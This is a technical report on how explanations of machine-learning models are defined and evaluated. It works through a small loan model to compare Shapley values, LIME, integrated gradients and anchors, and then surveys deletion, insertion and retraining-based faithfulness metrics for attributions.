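# Faithfulness, soundness, completeness and stability of AI explanations: formal definitions and why they differ

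## Explanations of a model's output and the four properties asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. A doctor may want to know which symptoms led a program to predict flu, and a bank customer may want to know why their loan was refused. Many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, are too complicated for people to find the reason by inspecting them, so researchers have built methods that take a finished model and produce a simpler statement about it. People who rely on these explanations tend to want them to be faithful, sound, complete and stable. Each term has several formal definitions, and the definitions can conflict.

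### Basic terms

This report treats a model as a function f. Its input is a list of feature values, such as a person's income and savings. Its output is either a class ("approve" or "refuse") or a numerical score, such as the probability of approval. A local explanation covers the output for one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs.

The most common explanation of a single output is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to that output. A rationale identifies a subset of the features as important without scoring them. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement, such as "if the applicant has a steady income and savings, the model approves the loan".

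To measure what a feature contributes, a method usually has to compare the input with one where the feature is absent, but most models cannot run on an input with missing values. Methods usually solve this by filling in values from a reference input, called a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what happens when that cause is absent. For image recognition, they suggest a black image. Replacing a feature's value with its baseline value is one kind of perturbation, which is any deliberate change to the input.

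### A loan model and its Shapley values

For example, a small loan model approves an application if the applicant has a steady income and also has savings, a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not) or both. Each input lists income, savings and guarantor in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model's score f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so it is 1 on three of the eight possible inputs: (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The applicant in this example has all three features and the baseline has none, so an attribution has to divide a difference of f(1,1,1) − f(0,0,0) = 1 among the features.

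Savings and a guarantor can replace each other. The model still approves the application if the applicant loses either one, but refuses it if the applicant loses both. Changing one feature at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging over orders. The method switches the features from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the score. A feature's Shapley value is the mean of these changes over every possible order.

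| Order of switching | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, savings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| savings, income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| savings, guarantor, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, savings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, savings, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

In the first row, income is added first and the score stays at 0, because income alone is not enough. Adding savings then raises the score to 1, and adding the guarantor doesn't change it. Income gets the credit in the four orders where it is not first. The three averages add up to 1, the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

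For n features the same calculation has a closed form. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S have the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, for a fixed way of representing absent features, it gives the only additive attribution with three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions, plus a constant for the starting point, to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's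 contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. Instead of using a single baseline, SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the absent features tend to take, given the ones that are present.

That choice can change the result completely. Suppose the baseline applicant has savings but no income and no guarantor. The model still refuses this applicant, so the difference to explain is still 1, but income now gets all of it in every order and the other two features get 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions.

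### LIME, integrated gradients and Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one near the input of interest. The method makes many perturbed copies of the input by switching random features off, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

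Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where π(z) is the closeness weight of copy z and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The first term is their measure of how unfaithful g is. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

The fit is rarely exact. If all eight inputs of the loan model count equally (LIME would give more weight to those nearer the applicant), the best-fitting weighted sum has weights of 3/4 for income, 1/4 for savings and 1/4 for the guarantor, with a constant of −1/4. This sum matches the model's output for the applicant, but for someone with only an income it gives 1/2 where the model gives 0.

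Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, is for models with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds up the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These attributions also sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, which the three researchers call completeness. The loan model jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient, but the polynomial income × (savings + guarantor − savings × guarantor) agrees with it on all eight inputs. On that polynomial, integrated gradients gives 2/3 to income and 1/6 each to savings and guarantor, the same as the Shapley values.

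Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the entire credit of 1. The Shapley calculation gives each feature 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have switched to their input values, and each feature switches second in half of the possible orders. Both attributions sum to the correct total, and they call it somewhat subjective to prefer one of them.

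Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed rules instead of linear explanations in *Anchors* (2018), because a reader cannot tell how far from the original input a linear explanation applies. If an explanation gives the word "not" a positive weight in the sentence "This movie is not bad", a reader may wrongly expect the same in other sentences. An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the input and almost guarantee the prediction. Among perturbed inputs that meet the conditions, the model must give the same output with probability at least τ, which they set to 0.95. This probability is the rule's precision, and the share of all perturbed inputs that meet the conditions is its coverage. Among rules that are precise enough, the method looks for one with wide coverage. For a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad, one anchor was a FICO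 credit score of 649 or lower.

On the loan model, with all eight inputs equally likely, "steady income" has a precision of only 3/4 and fails. "Steady income and savings" and "steady income and a guarantor" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. The definition doesn't determine which to choose, and whichever rule the search returns will leave out either savings or the guarantor, though the model treats them identically.

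### The four properties

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves. It is sound if its claims about the model are true. It is complete if it accounts for everything it should. It is stable if it, or the prediction it supports, stays the same under a specified kind of change, such as a slightly different input.

Which property matters most depends on who will use the explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on a list of things to change, so every item on it should affect the loan decision. The scientist can rule out false leads, and may be more concerned about missing a real interaction.

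None of the four sentences is precise enough to compute with. A metric is a formula that turns a property into a number for a given model, input and explanation. Defining one requires deciding how to interpret the explanation as a claim, what to check that claim against, and which inputs to check it on.

The attribution of 2/3 to income and 1/6 each to savings and the guarantor is correct as a statement about averages over six orders. But a loan officer might read it as a forecast of how the output changes when the applicant loses one feature. All three numbers would then be wrong, because losing the income lowers the output by 1, and losing only the savings or only the guarantor doesn't change it.

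It is also unsettled whether an explanation should be checked against the model's steps, its outputs or the world. A programmer could write the loan model as "income and (savings or guarantor)" or as "(income and savings) or (income and guarantor)". The two programs go through different steps but give the same output on every input. An explanation of the steps can therefore be true of one program and false of the other, and no test on outputs alone will detect the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues exclude such differences from attributions with their axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Checking an explanation against the world could mean asking whether people with savings really do repay, which the model's outputs cannot show.

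How often an explanation is right depends on the range of inputs it is checked against. Over all eight combinations, the rule "if income is steady, the model approves the loan" is right for three of the four applicants with a steady income. At a bank where every customer with a steady income also has savings, the rule is always right.

### Where the terms come from

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the 1990s, when researchers tried to turn trained neural networks into readable rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warned that extracted rules may make errors "of omission and of commission" relative to the network, and that only an exact copy of the network could avoid such errors. The later terms "completeness" and "soundness" concern much the same two kinds of error.

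Craven and Shavlik soon gave fidelity a numerical definition in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. They defined the tree's fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which it gives the same class as the network, and its accuracy as the percentage it classifies correctly. On heart-disease data, the tree's fidelity was 94.1% and its accuracy 81.8%. On DNA sequences known as promoters, its fidelity was 85.7% and its accuracy 87.6%. Because the tree was correct more often than it matched the network, it must have been right on some promoter examples where the network was wrong. Such examples raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity. The network was still more accurate overall, at 90.6%.

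In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle listed four criteria for extracted rules, namely fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Almost a decade later, Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described the list as the prevailing standard in the field. Comprehensibility depended on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Consistency meant that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike. This is an early form of stability and has little to do with the property that Lundberg and Lee later called consistency.

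Soundness and completeness come from formal logic, where a system of deduction is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) applied the terms to explanations, with soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". They treated both as matters of degree, and as separate dimensions of fidelity because a designer can lower either one without the other. They tested this on a music recommender that chose songs with 100 decision trees. They lowered soundness by describing a single simpler tree as if it were the real mechanism, and lowered completeness by showing fewer of the similar listeners the recommendation was based on and leaving out some kinds of information.

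Seventeen people used the recommender with one of four versions of the explanations. Those given the most sound and most complete version got three of the four best scores for understanding the system. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though very unsound explanations took people more effort to use and reduced their trust. The groups were so small that this result is only suggestive, and the definitions have lasted longer than the result. For instance, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) defines fidelity as soundness and completeness together, and notes that another well-known paper calls this combination "completeness".

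Craven and Shavlik had measured fidelity as agreement over a whole test set. With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, meaning the explanation must match the model's behaviour near one input. They noted that a feature can be important near that input but unimportant for the model overall, or the other way round.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to people, without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the fullest argument for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Suppose an explanation of the loan decision gives half the credit to income, half to savings and none to the guarantor. A banker may find it convincing, since savings are a familiar sign of a reliable borrower, but it misdescribes the model, which treats savings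 and a guarantor as interchangeable.

In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality,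 because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out tests that use the correct answers to the task, because explanations should be as faithful for a model's wrong answers as for its right ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature, but they traced the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which the two versions of the loan program already give us reason to doubt. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, if an explanation changes when the input and output barely do, that instability is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The third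 is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which would justify deleting the supposedly important parts to see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and it fails for the loan program, where savings and the guarantor do not contribute independently.

Researchers mostly used such tests to find a single counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, which loses information, so it is bound to deviate from the model's behavior on some inputs. Nearly every method will therefore fail a yes-or-no standard. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or in some regions of the input space but not in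 others. They left the formulas for such a scale to later work.

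## Faithfulness tested by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness change the input, record the model's new score, and compare it with what the explanation would lead a person to expect. If an explanation attributes an approval mostly to income, removing income from the input should lower the score a lot. The formulas differ in which features they change, what they replace them with, and which response from the model counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

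The loan model is small enough that we can try them by hand. The applicant again has a steady income, savings and a guarantor, and deleting a feature means setting it to its baseline value of 0. The table lists every possible deletion and the resulting fall in the score. The last two columns show the total credit that each of two attributions gives to the deleted features. One is (1, 0, 0), which gives income all the credit, and the other is the Shapley values, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

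| Deleted features | Fall in the score | Forecast from (1, 0, 0) | Forecast from the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| savings | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| guarantor | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| income, savings | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| savings, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Attributions as forecasts

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the score will change. Their metric, infidelity, is the mean squared error of that forecast:

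INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

Here φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation, which the test subtracts from the input x. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results to predict the fall in the score. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and a perfect prediction has an infidelity of 0.

Suppose the test deletes one feature at a time, each equally often. The attribution (1, 0, 0) predicts all three results exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are off by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives an infidelity of 1/18.

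If the test now deletes each of the seven sets equally often, the attribution (1, 0, 0) has an infidelity of 1/7. It makes only one error, but a large one. It predicts no change when the applicant loses both savings and guarantor, but the model then refuses the loan. The Shapley values are wrong on six of the seven deletions, mostly by a little, and their infidelity is lower, at 2/21. The ranking is reversed, although the model, the applicant and the two attributions are the same as before.

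Yeh and colleagues leave the distribution of perturbations open on purpose, and they work out which attribution wins under each choice. When the matrix E[I Iᵀ] has an inverse, the attribution with the least infidelity is

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[ I × (f(x) − f(x − I)) ],

which is the ordinary least-squares fit of the score changes to the perturbations. For the seven equally likely deletions it comes to (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), with an infidelity of 1/14. Those are the weights that the LIME-style fit gave earlier, when all eight inputs counted equally.

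Other well-known methods score best under other perturbations. The gradient is best when single features change by tiny amounts. Occlusion, which reports the fall in the model's output from each single deletion, is best when whole features are deleted one at a time. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of the feature sets that also forces the attributions to sum to the total difference. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best, and an infidelity figure means little unless the perturbations are stated.

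Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation where Yeh and colleagues use a squared error. They fix a number n, delete sets of n features, and calculate

corr( Σ φᵢ over the deleted features, f(x) − f(x with those features at baseline) )

across the sets. A high value means that deletions with more credit behind them tend to produce larger falls. The size of the forecasts no longer matters, only whether they go up and down with the real changes.

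With n = 1, both loan attributions therefore get the top score of 1, and so would (100, 0, 0). The banker's explanation from the previous section, with half the credit for income and half for savings, gets 1/2. With n = 2, the correlation is undefined because every pair of deletions lowers the model's output by exactly 1, leaving no variation. Large models rarely produce such exact ties, but the example shows how much depends on n, which the user chooses. The user also chooses the baseline, for which Bhatt and colleagues list several candidates, including the average of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero. In their experiments they tested only a random sample of the possible sets, so the correlations are estimates.

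### Rationales and rankings

A rationale has no numbers to forecast with, so its tests are simpler. One deletes the rationale, and the other deletes everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both for text classifiers. If R is the rationale and f(x) is the probability of the predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

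Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words that mattered. The sufficiency score should be low, because those words alone should be nearly enough. (Rule sufficiency, which a later section defines, is a probability over many inputs and has little to do with this score.)

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) |
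|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 0 | 1 |
| savings, guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| income, savings | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

The rationale "income" has the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score, because the model can't approve a loan without an income, but income alone isn't enough for approval. "Income and savings" does well on both. So does the rationale that names every feature, but the applicant learns nothing from it, so a comparison is only fair between rationales of similar length.

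DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. They turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They also average the two scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

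On film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for deleting words in random order. It was harder to rank a method that used gradients against one that used attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word. In five of the seven datasets, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, though most of the gaps were small. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offer their formulas as a starting point.

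For images, the usual approach is to delete pixels gradually. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove pixels from the most important to the least and plot the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good ranking makes this deletion curve drop early, so the area under it should be small. For the insertion curve, they start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so the area should be large.

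Such curves use only an attribution's ranking of the features. Both loan attributions rank income first, and if both rank savings second, their scores are identical at every step, going 1, 0, 0, 0 under deletion and 0, 0, 1, 1 under insertion. This kind of metric therefore cannot distinguish the attribution that gives savings no credit from the one that gives it 1/6.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval patch to a plain background may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They use a blurred background for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

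Deletion and insertion can also favour different kinds of explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and tests inputs close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. Insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, and deletion favours sharper ones. The paper prefers deletion for this reason, though its own method leads on deletion, while RISE leads on insertion.

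### A common template for the metrics

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe all these metrics with one template, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν.

The explanation is e. Each comparison, drawn from the distribution ν, pairs the original input with a changed one. The assessment ℓ scores the model's response, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by taking their mean. For infidelity, the comparisons are the chosen perturbations, ℓ is the negative squared error of the forecast, so that higher is better, and 𝒜 is the mean.

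To keep the template's parts separate, the rule for picking comparisons may not query the model to find convenient inputs, and the assessment may use only the model's scores before and after the change. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight published metrics into the template and sort them into three families.

| Family | Metric | Changed input | Response that improves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Any chosen perturbation | The fall equals the forecast |
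| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | A set of fixed size goes to baseline | Larger forecasts go with larger falls |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The rationale is missing | The score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked regions get random values, one more at each step | The score falls early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features get random noise | The score moves in either direction |
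| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale remains | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top-ranked features return to a blurred input | The score rises early |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | The remaining features get random noise | The score barely moves |

Metrics in the same family can still disagree. If a highlighted feature counted against the predicted class, deleting it raises that class's score. This lowers comprehensiveness but raises the prediction gap on important features, which uses the absolute size of the change.

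The rebuilt metrics rank explanations exactly as the originals do. Shanklin and colleagues take this as evidence that the eight metrics measure different quantities, rather than giving noisy estimates of one quantity that better sampling might bring into agreement. The quantities differ because requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't specify how to interpret it as a claim about the model. A person may read an attribution as a forecast, a ranking or a shortlist, and may read a rationale as identifying what the output depends on or what is enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing an interpretation based on how people will use the explanation.

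### Three metrics and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a single model and input on which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different attribution. The input has four features, all present, and the baseline has none. These are the model's scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
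| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |

Infidelity here uses single deletions, each equally likely. For the other two metrics, the rationale consists of the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
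| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Deleting feature 1 lowers the score by 12, from 20 to 8, and the other single deletions lower it by 3, 2 and 1. The first attribution matches all four drops, so its infidelity is 0. The second assigns only 2 to feature 1, and its errors of 10, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean square of 25.5.

Features 1 and 2 matter most individually, but the score is only 1 when they are the only features present. The first attribution therefore has the worst sufficiency score of the three, 20 − 1 = 19. The same low score helps the third attribution. Its rationale is features 3 and 4, and deleting them leaves features 1 and 2, so its comprehensiveness is also 20 − 1 = 19. The second attribution has the best sufficiency score because features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7, more than either of the other pairs.

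The model is ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing its scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking. Its features interact, which also caused the problem with savings and the guarantor in the loan example. A constructed case proves only that such reversals are possible, and a later section covers experiments on how often they happen.

### Inputs unlike the training data

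All these metrics rely on the model's score for an altered input. In the loan example the altered inputs are ordinary, since many applicants have no savings. But a photograph with half its pixels greyed out may be unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the model may have relied on the greyed-out pixels, or it may perform badly on such unfamiliar images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour. New classifiers trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the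 task, so loss of information explains only a small part of the first classifier's fall in accuracy.

This can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless features first. When they removed features in that order from the inputs of an already trained model, its accuracy soon dropped, as if the removed features were informative.

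An altered input can be unusual and still be appropriate, however. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes two problems that can arise in sampling. Changing features independently can produce combinations that are rare in the data or impossible values, such as a negative number for a quantity that cannot be negative. Neither problem proves that an explanation built on those samples is inaccurate, and someone testing a model's robustness may want odd inputs. The paper's test is whether the inputs suit the question the explanation is supposed to answer.

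One remedy is to replace the missing parts with realistic content from a generative model, which has learned what typical inputs look like. Sarpong and Commey regard this as the principled fix but note that the generative model may itself be wrong, so someone has to validate it too. The score also depends on what the generative model fills in.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different fix, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in both the training and the test set. ROAR replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains a classifier from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. It repeats this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five training runs at each level. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster.

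On the artificial dataset, ROAR exposed the bad ranking because accuracy did not fall until the informative features started being removed. On three large image datasets, three basic methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

But ROAR scores a retrained classifier, not the one that the method explained. For the loan model, suppose the data has one record for each of the eight possible inputs, labelled with the model's decision. If savings and guarantor are deleted from all eight, the original model refuses everyone, which is right for five records. A retrained model can learn to approve anyone with an income, which is right for seven. Someone who looked only at the retrained model might conclude that savings and guarantors hardly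 matter, although the original model approves nobody who has neither.

*GANMEX* (2020) also argues that ROAR's scores reflect the key features of the dataset more than they reflect any one model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a retrained model instead of the original. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may hold the same information. They test several removal levels partly to find the point at which no copy of that information remains.

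Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that attribution maps can score better on ROAR after blurring, which uses no knowledge of the model and so cannot add information about it. Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter did so in 74.

They give a small example of how this can happen. An input has two random binary features, and the correct label is a copy of the first. An attribution map points to whichever feature the model treats as important. Processing the map so that it always points to the first feature erases all its information about the model. But ROAR gives the processed map a better score, because removing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the label.

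For images, ROAR scores seem to depend in large part on the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained classifiers with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice used the model. Scattered missing pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, and blurring an attribution map makes it remove pixels in larger blocks. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative attribution.

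Retraining can also leak information. Removing a bird's outline leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained classifier can learn to recognise. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training without the explanations. They continue training (fine-tune) a copy of the original model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. They then test an explanation by deleting a random selection of its highlighted features, up to the same share of the input. The same fine-tuned copy works for every explanation method, so this takes much less computation than ROAR.

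The F-Fidelity paper tested its metric by degrading a good explanation method in steps, so the correct ranking of the versions was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did. Plain deletion sometimes scored random explanations higher than ones that matched the known answer.

The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it is still a different model. The limit on deletions also affects which dependencies the test can detect. If the limit on the loan model were one feature in three, the test could never delete savings and the guarantor together, so it would miss that the decision depends on having at least one of them.

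### Equal amounts of retained information

For language models, Zhao and Shan had proposed softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each word has an attribution between 0 and 1, and the test for sufficiency keeps the word with that probability. Otherwise it sets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. The test for comprehensiveness does the opposite and removes the word with that probability. Both measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. If Δ is that movement and Δ₀ is the movement when every word is zero, then

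Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ when keeping) / Δ₀,

Soft-NC = Δ when removing / Δ₀.

Higher values are better for both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that the amount of text left in place depends on the average attribution. For example, the attributions (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) are in the same proportions, but in the sufficiency test the first keeps two words out of four on average and the second keeps one. The first may get a better Soft-NS simply because the model receives more of the text.

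Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals the same target π for every method. They repeat the test for many values of π and compare the resulting curves. With Llama and Mistral models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected Soft-NC, and no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS.

This makes the amounts equal but also alters the attributions. To keep one word on average, the first attribution in the example needs an α of about 2.2 and becomes roughly (0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), while the second stays at (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The two attributions had the same proportions before the correction, but now they differ sharply. The corrected metric also treats attributions as probabilities of keeping a word, which suits some methods better than others. Shapley values, for instance, are shares of a difference and can be negative. The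 correction doesn't resolve the worry about strange inputs either, since each altered text still has some words set to zero.

Huang and Chan run their tests in two ways. In the first, the model recalculates its attention on the text with words missing, so the result includes the effect of any change in which words the model draws on. In the second, they keep the attention fixed from the original text, so the result mostly reflects the content of the missing words.

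### Training the model for deletion

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the objection as a reason to change how developers train models. Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions, and it applies to a stated family of changes to the model's input or internal state. The first condition, agreement, requires

| Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ | ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the actual change in the output score, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies, and ξ is a tolerance. It resembles infidelity, with a limit on every error in place of an average. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training included changes of that kind.

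Under this definition, ordinary deletion fails on validity when the model was never trained on inputs with parts missing. Gradients fail on agreement because the slope at one point may not predict the effect of removing a whole word.

The researchers, at the company Guide Labs, built a language model named Steerling-8B to satisfy both conditions. During training, a special mask symbol hides a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. The attribution for each word is the fall in the output score when the mask replaces it. This design appears to reduce capability only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used two to sixteen times as much computing power in training.

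Agreement is automatic for single words, because the attribution is a record of exactly those changes, but it can still fail for several words at once, even with good training data.

A masked version of the loan model shows this, and also how masking changes the measured quantity. Suppose the bank trains the model on all eight possible inputs equally often, hiding features at random. Its best output for a partly hidden applicant is the share of matching applicants who get approval. For an approved applicant with savings and a guarantor, hiding income lowers the output from 1 to 1/2, whereas setting income to 0 lowered it to 0. Hiding savings or the guarantor alone changes nothing, so the attribution is (1/2, 0, 0). Hiding both together lowers the output to 3/4, a fall of 1/4 that the attribution does not predict.

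The numbers are smaller because masking a value is different from setting it to 0. An income of 0 describes an applicant who has none, while a masked income describes an applicant whose income the bank doesn't know. With masking, the output depends on how common each kind of applicant was in the training data. If every customer with a steady income also had savings, hiding the savings and the guarantor would not change the score.

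## Faithfulness to the model or to the data

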